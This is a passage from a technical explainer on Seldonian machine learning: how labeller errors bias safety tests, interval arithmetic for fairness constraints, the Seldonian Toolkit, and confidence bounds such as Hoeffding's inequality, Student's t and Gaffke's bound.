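The derivations above assume that every label is correct. Suppose the labeller misses 30 per cent of harms and never marks a harmless outcome as harmful. The expected value of a label is then 0.7 × Pr(U | θ), so the algorithm tests the rate of recorded harm instead of the rate of actual harm.

Suppose the limit p is 5 per cent and the true rate is 6 per cent, which makes the solution unacceptable. The recorded rate is 0.7 times the true rate, or 4.2 per cent. With δ at 5 per cent, a t-test approves this solution about 35 per cent of the time with 1,000 labelled outcomes and about 99 per cent of the time with 10,000. With correct labels, it would approve the solution less than 1 per cent of the time in either case. The test in effect enforces a limit of 5/0.7, or 7.1 per cent, on the true rate, so collecting more labels makes the algorithm more likely to approve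 solutions whose true rates lie between 5 and 7.1 per cent.

Some automated labellers are worse than this example. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model used to check AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The checker caught about a fifth of the defect patterns and flagged nothing on one data set, so a recorded rate near zero from such a checker is almost no evidence about the true rate.

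If the labeller's error rates are known, the user can move the limit to compensate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive the conversion for testing whether a language model's failure rate is below a threshold:

recorded limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true limit

TPR is the share of real harms that the labeller marks, and FPR is the share of harmless outcomes that the labeller marks by mistake. With a TPR of 70 per cent and no false alarms, a true limit of 5 per cent becomes a recorded limit of 3.5 per cent. If the labeller also marks 2 per cent of harmless outcomes, the recorded limit should rise to 5.4 per cent, and a user who left it at 5 per cent would be slightly too strict.

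An equivalent remedy is to correct the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that makes the estimated rate unbiased when the error rates are known. In the example without false alarms, this means dividing each label by 0.7, so ĝⱼ = lⱼ/0.7 − p is again an unbiased estimate of Pr(U | θ) − p.

The error rates are usually unknown, so people have to check a sample of the labels to estimate them. Feng and colleagues lower the recorded limit further to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose people check 200 outcomes and find ten harms, seven of which the labeller had marked, with no false alarms. By their formula, with another 10,000 machine-labelled outcomes and δ at 5 per cent, the algorithm should approve a solution only if its recorded rate is below about 2.3 per cent. If people check 2,000 outcomes and find that the labeller had marked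 70 of 100 harms, the cut-off rises to about 3.0 per cent. The number of harms in the checked sample matters most here, so calibrating for rare harms requires checking many outcomes.

Feng and colleagues' theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow, and its proof uses normal approximations, although they describe the guarantee as holding at any sample size. An algorithm built on this theorem would therefore be quasi-Seldonian. They also warn that the result is relative to the human labels, so it doesn't count any harm that the human checkers also miss.

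Requiring only that the rate of harm not increase gives some protection against a labeller who misses harms. If the labeller misses 30 per cent of harms from both solutions, the recorded difference is 0.7 times the true difference and has the right sign. The sign can be wrong if the labeller misses a larger share of one solution's harms than of the other's. Suppose the current solution causes harm in 5 per cent of cases and the labeller misses 10 per cent of those harms, while the new solution causes harm in 6 per cent of cases and the labeller misses 30 per cent. The recorded rates are then 4.5 and 4.2 per cent, so the new solution looks safer even though it causes more harm.

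*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found errors of this kind when a language model graded two others on exam questions. The labels marked correct answers instead of harms, but the arithmetic is the same. On mathematics questions, the true difference between the two models was 0.3 percentage points, but one judge's raw grades showed a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. On biology questions, the same judge's grades were nearly uninformative for one model and moderately informative for the other. Fiedler also found that correcting for the judge's errors can produce misleading results when the correction assumes the same error rates for both models. In one biology comparison, the corrected estimate showed a difference in the wrong direction with high confidence.

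A Seldonian algorithm is especially vulnerable to this problem because it searches for solutions with few recorded harms, and some of the solutions it favours will cause harms that the labeller tends to miss. A miss rate measured on the current system may therefore underestimate the miss rate for a new solution, so it is safer to have people check labels for the solution under test.

### What δ does not cover

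The failure probability δ covers sampling error, the chance that the data happen to make an unacceptable solution look acceptable. Sampling error shrinks as the data grow, and the algorithm can estimate its likely size from the data. The missed harms above are measurement error, which does not shrink with more data. The algorithm also cannot estimate measurement error from the data, because a harm that the labeller missed has the same label as a harmless outcome.

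A badly chosen definition can defeat the purpose of a constraint even when every label is correct. Suppose the employer's function marks a prediction as undesirable when it is more than one point below the applicant's true aptitude. The current system is the least-squares line (2/3)x, and the employer wants a new line that does not increase the overall rate of these mistakes. The current line makes them for 18.6 per cent of group A and 3.7 per cent of group B, or 11 per cent overall. The line with slope 1, which has no gap between the groups, makes them for 16 per cent of each group. A Seldonian algorithm would be right to reject that line because it raises the overall rate. But an employer who chose this constraint to protect group A would have ruled out the line that treats the groups equally.

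The framework also doesn't protect against harms that no constraint covers. Thomas and colleagues state that it does not address "avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered". An employer who constrains the gap between men and women gets no guarantee about older applicants, and the algorithm may treat them worse if that improves accuracy.

Labelling relaxes this limit slightly. A person reviewing past outcomes can mark one as harmful without having imagined that harm beforehand, which a formula written in advance cannot do. But the harm still has to appear in those outcomes, and the person has to notice it. A harm that shows up only years later, or among people the data do not cover, will get a label of 0.

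### How much of the burden moves to the designer

Thomas and colleagues claim that their framework shifts the burden of ensuring good behaviour from an algorithm's user to its designer. UMass Amherst argues that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how its designers could have enabled the user to prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong.

The claim is largely right about the statistical work. The user supplies ĝ, ε and δ instead of searching for a penalty weight, and the designer's proof covers every ĝ in the permitted class. The designer needs to write that proof only once, and experts can check it for all later users.

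But the guarantee is only as good as ĝ, and the user is responsible for ĝ. Thomas and colleagues rightly leave it to the user to decide what counts as harm. In discussing insulin dosing, they let practitioners decide whether a slight increase in mildly low blood sugar would be acceptable in return for a large fall in high blood sugar, and what "slight" and "mildly" should mean. The user also has to notice statistical problems, for example that |Zᵢ| is a biased estimator, that the same person appears in several rows of the data, or that the labeller misses 30 per cent of harms. A user who doesn't know statistics may miss all of these, and the algorithm will still run without reporting an error.

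Thomas and colleagues chose the constraints themselves in the *Science* paper's experiments. In the insulin simulations, a formula scored low blood sugar from the simulator's readings, so there was no human labeller to make mistakes. The experiments show that the algorithms can enforce a properly specified constraint. Finding out whether ordinary users, such as doctors or recruiters, would specify the constraints they intended would take a study of those users.

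A designer can take on more of the remaining work by building better interfaces. For common measures such as false negative rates, the designer can write and check the estimators in advance, so the user only has to combine them in an equation. This also works for quantities that have no unbiased estimator of their own.

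## Building constraints from several estimated quantities

The estimators described so far work for a single rate or for a difference between two rates. They do not work directly for the 80 per cent rule, a test for discrimination in hiring that a California advisory committee developed in 1971. Under this rule, an employer who hires half of its male applicants must hire at least two-fifths of its female applicants. Machine learning researchers apply the same rule to classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, and call it disparate impact. If a classifier selects a share p_M of men and a share p_F of women, the rule requires

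min(p_M / p_F, p_F / p_M) ≥ 0.8.

Comparing one man with one woman gives 0, 1 or a division by zero, none of which is a useful estimate of p_M / p_F. Larger samples reduce the error but cannot remove the bias. For a fixed number of women, the expected value of any statistic computed from their outcomes is a polynomial in p_F. Since 1/p_F is not a polynomial, no such statistic estimates it correctly on average for every value of p_F. Taking the smaller of p_M / p_F and p_F / p_M adds another bias. If a classifier selects 40 per cent of each group, the true value is 1, but in samples of 100 men and 100 women the smaller ratio averages about 0.88, because any difference between the samples makes it less than 1.

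A user who is comfortable with algebra can avoid the ratio. The rule holds exactly when 0.8 × p_M − p_F ≤ 0 and 0.8 × p_F − p_M ≤ 0, and the left side of each inequality has an unbiased estimator. But each new definition of harm needs its own rearrangement, and a user who makes a mistake gets a guarantee about the wrong quantity.

### Typing the constraint as an expression

UMass Amherst credits Stephen Giguere, a co-author of the *Science* paper, with a more general remedy. The program estimates the simpler quantities that make up g, called base variables, rather than g itself, and derives a bound on g from their bounds. The designer supplies common base variables, and the user types an equation that combines them. Giguere's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021), sets out the method in full.

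In the constraint function |FN_male − FN_female| − 0.1, FN is a group's false negative rate, the share of its truly positive cases that the classifier labels negative. The program parses the expression into a tree with the two rates as leaves at the bottom. A subtraction joins them, the absolute value is above that, and the subtraction of 0.1 is at the top.

The program then computes a list of numbers for each base variable. For FN_male, it keeps only the men whose true label is positive, and records 1 for each man the classifier labels negative and 0 for each of the rest. Each number is an unbiased estimate of the men's false negative rate. The program then uses one of the methods in the next section to compute a confidence interval, made up of a lower and an upper confidence bound, from these numbers.

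Finally, the program carries the intervals up the tree using interval arithmetic. If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, then:

- x + y lies between a + c and b + d.
- x − y lies between a − d and b − c.
- x × y lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.
- x / y lies between the smallest and the largest of a/c, a/d, b/c and b/d, unless the interval for y contains zero, in which case the quotient could be anything.
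- |x| lies between 0 and the larger of −a and b if the interval for x contains zero. If the whole interval is negative, the program reverses its signs.

Suppose the intervals for the two false negative rates are [0.20, 0.26] for men and [0.17, 0.23] for women.

| Part of the expression | Interval |
|---|---|
| FN_male | [0.20, 0.26] |
| FN_female | [0.17, 0.23] |
| FN_male − FN_female | [−0.03, 0.09] |
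| abs(FN_male − FN_female) | [0, 0.09] |
| abs(FN_male − FN_female) − 0.1 | [−0.10, −0.01] |

The upper bound on g is −0.01. Since this is below zero, the classifier passes.

The 80 per cent rule works the same way, with g = 0.8 − min(p_M / p_F, p_F / p_M). Suppose the selection rate is in [0.40, 0.46] for men and [0.38, 0.44] for women. Then p_M / p_F is at least 0.40/0.44, or 0.909, and p_F / p_M is at least 0.38/0.46, or 0.826. The smaller ratio is therefore at least 0.826, so g is at most 0.8 − 0.826 = −0.026, and the classifier passes.

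### Sharing the failure probability

The bound on g is valid whenever every interval contains the true value of its base variable. To keep the chance of any miss within δ, Giguere uses the union bound and, with k base variables, lets each interval miss with probability at most δ/k. With δ at 5 per cent and two base variables, each interval may miss with probability at most 2.5 per cent, which the program splits into 1.25 per cent for each end.

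Some constraints need only one end of an interval. If the user requires a false positive rate of at most 0.2, only an upper bound on the rate matters, and that bound can use the full 5 per cent. If the user requires a true positive rate of at least 0.88, only a lower bound matters. A program can determine which bounds it needs by working down the tree from the top, where it needs an upper bound on g. An upper bound on x − y requires an upper bound on x and a lower bound on y. An upper bound on |x| requires both ends of the interval for x, because x could be far from zero in either direction.

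The choice of rule affects how much data the user needs. An employer who wants only to ensure that women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's needs a lower bound for women and an upper bound for men, so each bound is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of error. The two-way rule, which also requires men's rate to be at least 80 per cent of women's, needs both bounds for each group, so each bound is allowed only 1.25 per cent. With normal approximations, the two-way rule needs about 30 per cent more data to get bounds equally close to the sample rates.

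This division is more cautious than necessary for the false negative example, as it was for the two-sided constraint in the previous section. The gap can be too large in only one direction, so only two of the four bounds could cause a wrong pass, and each could be allowed 2.5 per cent.

### Intervals that are wider than necessary

Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as a separate quantity. In an example from Giguere's dissertation, a constraint adds the average of a quantity to the average of its negative, so the total is always zero. If the first average lies in [0.2, 0.3], the program computes an interval of [−0.3, −0.2] for the second and [−0.1, 0.1] for the total.

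The way a constraint is written can change whether a classifier passes the test. Suppose a bank's classifier wrongly rejects a share FN of all applicants and correctly approves a share TP. The bank wants the proportion of good applicants it rejects, FN / (FN + TP), to be at most 0.32. If FN lies in [0.04, 0.06] and TP in [0.14, 0.16], the upper bound is 0.06 / (0.04 + 0.14), or 0.333, and the classifier fails. But this calculation uses 0.06 for FN in the numerator and 0.04 in the denominator, which cannot both be right. If the bank writes the same quantity as 1 / (1 + TP/FN), each variable appears once, the upper bound falls to 0.30, and the classifier passes.

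Each selection rate appears twice in the 80 per cent rule, but this does not affect the test, because the lower bound of 0.826 comes from a single possible pair of rates, 0.46 for men and 0.38 for women.

The bound can also be too cautious when no variable repeats. Intervals like those in the false negative example would come from about 1,000 men and 900 women with positive labels. The gap reaches its upper bound of 0.09 only if the men's rate is at the top of its interval and the women's rate is at the bottom. It is unlikely that both samples are that far off in opposite directions. A direct test of the difference, with 2.5 per cent on each side, would give an upper bound of about 0.067.

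An alternative is to pair men with women. The data efficiency of pairing depends on the bound, although Giguere argues that pairing severely reduces it. In this example, a t-test on 900 pairs would give an upper bound of about 0.068, which is tighter than the 0.09 from separate intervals. If the two groups have similar variances, pairing with a t-test does worse only when one group is at least about 18 times larger than the other. With Hoeffding's inequality, separate intervals do better once one group is about 1.4 times larger.

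A designer can avoid much of this loss by making the gap itself a base variable. According to UMass Amherst, the interface could accept any quantity for which the user can compute a confidence interval, even without an unbiased estimator. This would also help with quantities that typed expressions handle poorly. Giguere's grammar cannot parse an average defined in terms of another average, such as the variance E[(X − E[X])²]. A user could type the equivalent E[X²] − E[X] × E[X], but interval arithmetic would treat the averages as unrelated and give a wide interval.

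Testing a constraint on a ratio takes a lot of data when selection rates are low. Suppose the sample selection rates for men and women are equal. With normal approximations and δ at 5 per cent, a classifier that selects half of each group needs about 410 people per group to pass the 80 per cent rule. One that selects 10 per cent needs about 3,700 per group, and one that selects 2 per cent needs about 20,000.

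Wide intervals lead to more "No Solution Found" results, but they do not make the algorithm approve more harmful solutions. Giguere checked whether the bounds were valid using records of 5,278 people convicted of crimes, published by the news organisation ProPublica. Giguere trained one model to predict reoffending and treated these people as the whole population, so that the true value of g was known. Giguere then computed upper bounds on g from 1,000 random samples of 1,000 records each, for five definitions of fairness. For every definition, at least 95 per cent of the bounds were above the true value. The t-test gave bounds closer to the true value than Hoeffding's inequality did, but both were loose for the definition with four base variables. Because the model was fixed, this tested only the bounds, not a complete learning algorithm.

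### Predicting grades under five definitions of fairness

Thomas and colleagues tested complete algorithms on the data from 43,303 Brazilian university students that they had also used for regression. The classifiers used nine entrance exam scores to predict whether a student's grade point average would be at least 3.0, and had no access to the student's gender. They ran the experiment five times with δ at 5 per cent, each time with a different constraint on the treatment of men and women.

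| Definition | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---:|
| Disparate impact | Smaller ratio of the rates of positive predictions | at least 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Gap in the rates of positive predictions | at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap in false negative rates | at most 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | Gap in false positive rates | at most 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | Gap in false negative rates plus gap in false positive rates | at most 0.35 |

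The experiment had 250 trials for each amount of training data. Each trial drew a training set at random and used a larger sample of the remaining students to measure accuracy and fairness. The trials measured the classifiers' accuracy, the solution rate (how often an algorithm returned a classifier at all) and the failure rate (how often it broke the constraint).

The researchers compared a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian algorithm with several standard methods, such as logistic regression, and with two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn limits differences in quantities such as error rates. The version they used could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds, so they used equalized odds as a substitute for the other three definitions of fairness. Fairness Constraints targets disparate impact, but it limits the covariance between gender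 and the model's predictions because that is easier to optimise than disparate impact itself. They ran it with limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, and used the same values for Fairlearn when it enforced a substitute. In Fairlearn, a limit of 1.0 has no effect, because two rates cannot differ by more than 1.

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms had failure rates below 5 per cent for all five definitions and every amount of data. The standard methods usually broke the constraints, even with large training sets. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints satisfied them in some settings, but both often returned unfair classifiers when there was little data, even for the definitions they were built to enforce. With 250 trials, an algorithm whose true failure rate was 5 per cent would usually show a rate between 2 and 8 per cent, so the experiment can detect large violations of δ but not small ones.

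This protection came with low accuracy and solution rates in some cases, according to the supplement, although the main paper describes the results as coming "without significant losses to accuracy". With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair. With little data, they often returned No Solution Found, while the other methods always returned a classifier. Much of the difference in failure rates on small training sets therefore comes from the cases in which the Seldonian algorithms returned no classifier.

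### Learning from decisions already made

In the grade experiment, the true label is enough to check any possible prediction. In other problems, the records often contain only the outcome of the decision that was made. A tutoring system can record how a student did after one tutorial, but not how the same student would have done after another. Learning a better decision rule from such records, when each case involves a single decision, is called the offline contextual bandit problem.

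Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) presented an algorithm called RobinHood in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*. The user can again type an expression over base variables, and the program carries their bounds up a tree. The base variables now describe what would happen under a new policy, so the program must reweight the old outcomes by importance sampling, which a later section explains. The paper proves that RobinHood returns an unfair solution with probability no greater than the user's limit and, under further assumptions, that it finds a fair solution if one exists and there is enough data.

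They tested RobinHood on three applications:

- A tutoring system, with data from a user study and several fairness definitions, some of them new.
- Loan approval, using a standard set of German credit records and well-known fairness definitions.
- Predicting whether people convicted of crimes would reoffend, using ProPublica's data.

In all three, RobinHood produced policies that met the fairness constraints and performed competitively with other bandit algorithms.

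The reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper add some qualifications. One reviewer observed that the failure rates of the competing algorithms approached RobinHood's as the training data grew, which suggests that the guarantee matters most when data are scarce. Another asked why the algorithm returns No Solution Found when a policy that chooses at random would already be fair. Random choice gives everyone the same chance of each decision, so it satisfies a constraint on selection rates. But it can fail a constraint on results, for example when the same tutorials help one group more than another. Where random choice is acceptable, the user can adopt it as the fallback. A third objected to calling the solutions "fair" when the algorithm checks only a statistical property, since fairness also depends on how people build and use the model. That objection applies equally to the grade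 experiment.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data sets and may be too conservative. The difficulty with scaling comes from RobinHood's black-box search, which tries solutions without using gradients (the directions in which small changes improve a solution). Typed constraints do not require black-box search, but they add to the conservatism when they produce wide intervals.

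### The Seldonian Toolkit

Early Seldonian experiments used custom code. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) describes a software package that lets other developers use the method. The package has three parts: a graphical interface for writing constraints, an Engine that trains and tests models, and an Experiments library that measures how an algorithm performs with different amounts of data.

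The user can assemble a constraint from blocks on the screen or type it as text. Demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.15, for example, is

`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

where PR is the rate of positive predictions and M and F are columns in the data that mark men and women. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, expressions can use the four arithmetic operations and the functions min, max, abs and exp. A user can also combine attributes, for example to limit the false positive rate among women of one race. The Seldonian Toolkit's documentation of *BaseNode*, the part of the program that represents a base variable, lists separate shares of δ for the lower and upper bounds. A developer could use these to give a larger share to a small group, whose interval is usually wider.

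Hoag and colleagues illustrate the tradeoffs with invented data on house prices in two zip codes and a constraint that predictions be similarly accurate in both. Ordinary linear regression broke the constraint every time, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. However, the Seldonian algorithm's predictions were less accurate, and it returned no solution until it had about 1,000 records.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* shows how the Experiments library produces such results. It treats 1,000 German credit records as the whole population and draws 50 data sets from them at random with replacement. The algorithm runs on 15 different amounts of data from each, for 750 runs in total. According to the tutorial, the resulting rates are only estimates for the user's actual problem. The tutorial computes the failure rate only among runs that returned a solution, so the plotted rate can exceed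 δ even when the algorithm satisfies its behavioural constraint.

In September 2026, the toolkit's homepage, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, stated that the software supported only parametric models, such as linear models and neural networks, and not random forests or support vector machines. Users could specify constraints in the graphical interface, but they still had to program to build and train a model, a requirement that future releases were planned to remove. *Tutorial E* says that the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. These rely on approximations such as the t-test, so Hoag and colleagues' description of the toolkit's guarantees as provable is too strong for them.

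*Tutorial E* also repeats the grade experiment, using logistic regression trained by gradient descent instead of the 2019 study's black-box search, and 50 trials for each amount of data instead of 250. It sets the tolerance for demographic parity at 0.2, although the 2019 supplement gives 0.15. The general pattern was the same. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to return a solution, but it was the only method that satisfied the constraints at every sample size. The new version of the algorithm needed slightly less data than the 2019 one. The repeat is weaker evidence than the original, because even 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. It is also not an independent replication, since it uses the same students' records and comes from the project that developed the method.

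Fairlearn changed the most. The 2019 version never reached the best accuracy, but version 0.7.0 came close with almost any amount of data, so the 2019 comparison understates how accurate Fairlearn has become. Version 0.7.0 still violated the fairness constraints, and it violated the disparate impact constraint with high probability at most sample sizes.

*Tutorial E* attributes these failures to the lack of a safety test, in which a Seldonian algorithm checks a trained model on held-out data. The model can come from any training method that has not used those data. A developer could therefore train a classifier with Fairlearn, keep its accuracy, and return it only if it passed the test.

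## The safety test

The safety test takes a trained candidate θc and safety data that played no part in training it. It has three steps:

1. Apply the constraint estimator ĝ to the safety data, which gives n independent estimates of g(θc).
2. From these estimates, compute an upper confidence bound U, which falls below g(θc) with probability at most δ.
3. Return θc if U is at most zero. Otherwise, return No Solution Found.

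With several constraints, the algorithm computes a bound for each one and returns the candidate only if every bound is at most zero.

Suppose the employer in the résumé problem has 8,000 applicants in the safety data, half from each group, and the candidate solution is a line with a slope of 0.98. Its true gap, which the employer does not know, is −0.04, within the tolerance of 0.1. Pairing the applicants gives 4,000 differences Z with a standard deviation of about 1.39. With δ at 5 per cent, each of the two constraints gets 2.5 per cent, and Student's t-test puts each bound 0.043 above the sample average.

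If the average of Z is −0.045, the upper bound on d(θ) − ε is −0.045 + 0.043 − 0.1 = −0.102, and the upper bound on −d(θ) − ε is 0.045 + 0.043 − 0.1 = −0.012. Both are below zero, so the algorithm returns the line. If the average happens to be −0.06, the bound on −d(θ) − ε rises to 0.003 and the algorithm returns NSF, even though the line is acceptable.

Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C* gives the bounds from a run of the Seldonian Toolkit on synthetic data. The user requires a line whose mean squared error is between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ set to 10 per cent for each limit. The candidate line's mean squared error on the safety data is about 1.61. The upper bounds on the two constraint functions are −0.245 and −0.271. Both are below zero, so the toolkit returns the line.

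### Why the test satisfies the constraint

Write D₁ for the candidate data, D₂ for the safety data and U(θ, D₂) for the bound. A valid bound satisfies

Pr(U(θ, D₂) ≥ g(θ)) ≥ 1 − δ for every fixed θ.

Now hold D₁ fixed. This also fixes the candidate, and since D₂ is independent of D₁, the bound's guarantee applies to that candidate. If g(θc) ≤ 0, the algorithm cannot fail, because both of its possible answers are acceptable. If g(θc) > 0, it fails only when U(θc, D₂) ≤ 0, which means that the bound lies below the true value. Either way,

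Pr(g(a(D)) > 0, given D₁) ≤ Pr(U(θc, D₂) < g(θc), given D₁) ≤ δ.

Since this is true for every D₁, it is also true on average over D₁, which is what the behavioural constraint requires. With several constraints, the same argument applies to each one separately, because having to pass the other tests can only make a wrong approval less likely.

The proof makes no assumption about how the algorithm found the candidate, so a poor method of choosing it leads to more NSFs but does not raise the failure probability above δ. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a page of UMass Amherst's tutorial, draws the same conclusion.

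The last inequality in the proof fails if the candidate was chosen using D₂, because the bound is guaranteed only for a θ chosen without using D₂. Suppose a network memorises all 10,000 malignant tumours in the safety data and classifies every other tumour as benign. It passes the test every time because it misses none of those tumours, but it would miss nearly all malignant tumours in new patients. The algorithm's failure probability is then 100 per cent, whatever the value of δ. A milder version arises if scans of the same tumour end up in both D₁ and D₂.

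### Hoeffding's inequality and the range of ĝ

The proof works with any valid bound. The Seldonian algorithm in the *Science* paper's supplement uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent measurements all lie in a known interval of length b, the probability that their average falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

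U = average of ĝ + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The second term is the margin, and halving it takes four times as much data. It depends on the range of the measurements, not on how much they vary within that range, so Hoeffding's bound is very conservative when most measurements are close together.

Here b must be the range of ĝ itself. For the tumour constraint, ĝ is either 0.999 or −0.001, so b is 1. For the résumé constraint, ĝ is the difference between two prediction errors, shifted by ε. If the errors can lie anywhere in an interval of length r, their difference can lie anywhere between −r and r, so b is 2r.

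The pseudocode that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019 applies the input b to the differences without this adjustment. It describes b in two places as the range of possible prediction errors and in a third as the largest magnitude of a prediction error. If b is the range of one error, the margin should be twice as wide. If b is the largest magnitude, one error can lie anywhere between −b and b, so the difference has a range of 4b and the margin should be four times as wide. The worst case under the second reading is that errors of b and −b are equally common in both groups. With δ at 5 per cent, a line just over the limit would then pass about 17 per cent of the time.

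This mistake probably did not affect the results. In the résumé problem, a prediction error can be as large as 6 in either direction, but the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even with b set to 6, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin about three times as wide as the one from Student's t-test. In 200 trials for each amount of data, the algorithm that used Hoeffding's inequality never returned an unacceptable line.

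A designer can also make the margin smaller. Because the two applicants in a pair are independent, the designer can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 2n errors as separate measurements. The margin is then √2 times the margin for a single error, instead of twice.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

Student's t-test replaces the range with the spread of the sample:

U = average of ĝ + t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ × σ̂/√n

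Here σ̂ is the sample standard deviation, and t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ is a percentile of Student's t-distribution, which is about 1.96 when δ is 2.5 per cent and n is large. The user does not need to know the range of ĝ.

The t-test assumes that the average of the measurements is normally distributed. For independent measurements, this is exactly true only if each measurement is normally distributed, so it is never exactly true for yes-or-no outcomes. The central limit theorem makes it approximately true in large samples, but does not give the sample size needed.

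In the résumé problem, Thomas and colleagues found that their algorithm needed about 10,000 applicants to return a line more often than not when it used Student's t-test, and about 300,000 when it used Hoeffding's inequality. The t-test version also kept its failure rate below 5 per cent, as one would expect when the measurements follow a bell curve.

In the simplest form of the bootstrap, the algorithm draws n values at random from the n measurements, with replacement, and records their average. It repeats this thousands of times and sets its bound at the value that a fraction 1 − δ of the averages fall below. This assumes that the sample resembles the population. Like the t-test, the bootstrap becomes accurate as the sample grows but has no guarantee at any particular sample size.

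### Valid bounds that adapt to the spread

Every valid bound requires some limit on the data. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a test of an average is useless if it has to be valid for every distribution with a finite mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) begins from this result. An algorithm with a failure probability of at most δ for every such distribution would therefore approve even a perfect solution with probability at most δ, because a tiny chance of enormous harm can raise the average a great deal without showing up in the sample. To get a valid upper bound, the user has to know the largest value a measurement can take. The squared errors in the toolkit's example have no maximum, so the bounds the toolkit prints must rely on an approximation.

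When the range is known, a bound can use the sample's spread and still be valid. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, from 2009, is

U = average of ĝ + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The last term allows for the chance that the sample's spread is misleadingly small. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the middle term dominates in large samples. But the bound never becomes as tight as Student's t. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) gives its limiting width, which for δ = 0.025 puts the bound 2.96 standard errors above the average, compared with 1.96 for the t-test.

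In 2024, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas published bounds based on betting. To check whether the true average could be as high as m, the algorithm simulates a gambler who starts with one dollar. Before each measurement, the gambler bets some money that it will be below m, then wins or loses an amount proportional to the measurement's distance from m. If the true average is m or higher, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the gambler has at most a δ chance of finishing with 1/δ dollars or more. If the gambler finishes with that much, the algorithm rules out m. The upper bound is the highest value that the algorithm cannot rule out.

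The staking strategy determines how tight the bound is. The gambler may use past measurements to set each stake, so the bound can adapt to their spread. With a simple strategy and δ = 0.025, the bound is about 2.72 standard errors above the average in large samples. Vorácek and Orabona tightened the bound in *STaR-Bets* (2025) by recalculating the stakes as the target gets closer. In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) derived a strategy whose bound approaches 1.96 standard errors above the average, the figure given by the normal distribution, and proved that earlier strategies do not achieve this.

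Betting bounds also allow measurements to depend on earlier ones, as long as every measurement has the same expected value, whatever came before it. For example, the bounds would remain valid if measurements became more variable after a run of high ones.

For independent measurements, the most important recent result concerns a bound that Gaffke's work suggested in 2005. It is simple to describe:

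1. Add one imaginary measurement, equal to the largest possible value, to the n real ones.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that add up to 1, with all such sets of weights equally likely, and compute the weighted average.
3. Take as the bound the number that this weighted average stays below with probability 1 − δ.

Learned-Miller and Thomas studied this bound in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019), when its validity was still a conjecture. They pointed out that, if valid, it would be the first guaranteed bound about as tight as Student's t. Vlassis and Thomas proved it valid in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (2026). Philip Thomas, the lead author of the *Science* paper, co-authored both papers on the bound.

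Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, then proved that Gaffke's bound approaches the normal one as the sample grows. They also showed that another valid bound is never looser and sometimes tighter, but the improvement is too small to matter in most applications. According to *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026), no valid bound that ranks samples in the same order can improve on it. The same paper notes that the guarantee for Gaffke's bound covers only measurements with the same expected value. If a hospital group takes a fixed number of cases from each of several hospitals with different miss rates, the proof does not cover the average rate across them, whereas Hoeffding's inequality does.

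The table compares the margins for 1,000 measurements with a range of 1, a standard deviation of 0.25 and δ = 0.025. The figure for Gaffke's bound assumes that the measurements are spread symmetrically around the middle of the range. The figure for betting is the large-sample value for a simple strategy.

| Bound | What it requires | Margin |
|---|---|---:|
| Hoeffding | Independent measurements, known range | 0.043 |
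| Maurer and Pontil | Independent measurements, known range | 0.034 |
| Betting | Known range, same expected value whatever came before | 0.021 |
| Gaffke | Independent measurements, same expected value, known maximum | 0.016 |
| Student's t | Normally distributed average | 0.016 |
| Bootstrap | Sample that resembles the population | 0.016 |

Hoeffding's inequality would require about 7,700 measurements to match the margin that Student's t gives with 1,000. Gaffke's bound avoids the need for those extra measurements, so there is little reason to use a quasi-Seldonian algorithm when a constraint's estimates are independent and have a known maximum.

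Gaffke's interval also does well in small samples. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared two-sided 95 per cent intervals for measurements that can be 0, ½ or 1. Rescaled, these become the values −1, 0 and 1 that a user gets by comparing harm labels for a new and a current solution. With 30 measurements, the average width was 0.25 for Student's t, 0.27 for Gaffke, 0.32 for betting, 0.47 for Hoeffding and 0.85 for Maurer and Pontil. Abraham's software computes Gaffke's interval in less than a millisecond, so computing time is no reason to prefer the t-test.

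### When Student's t misleads

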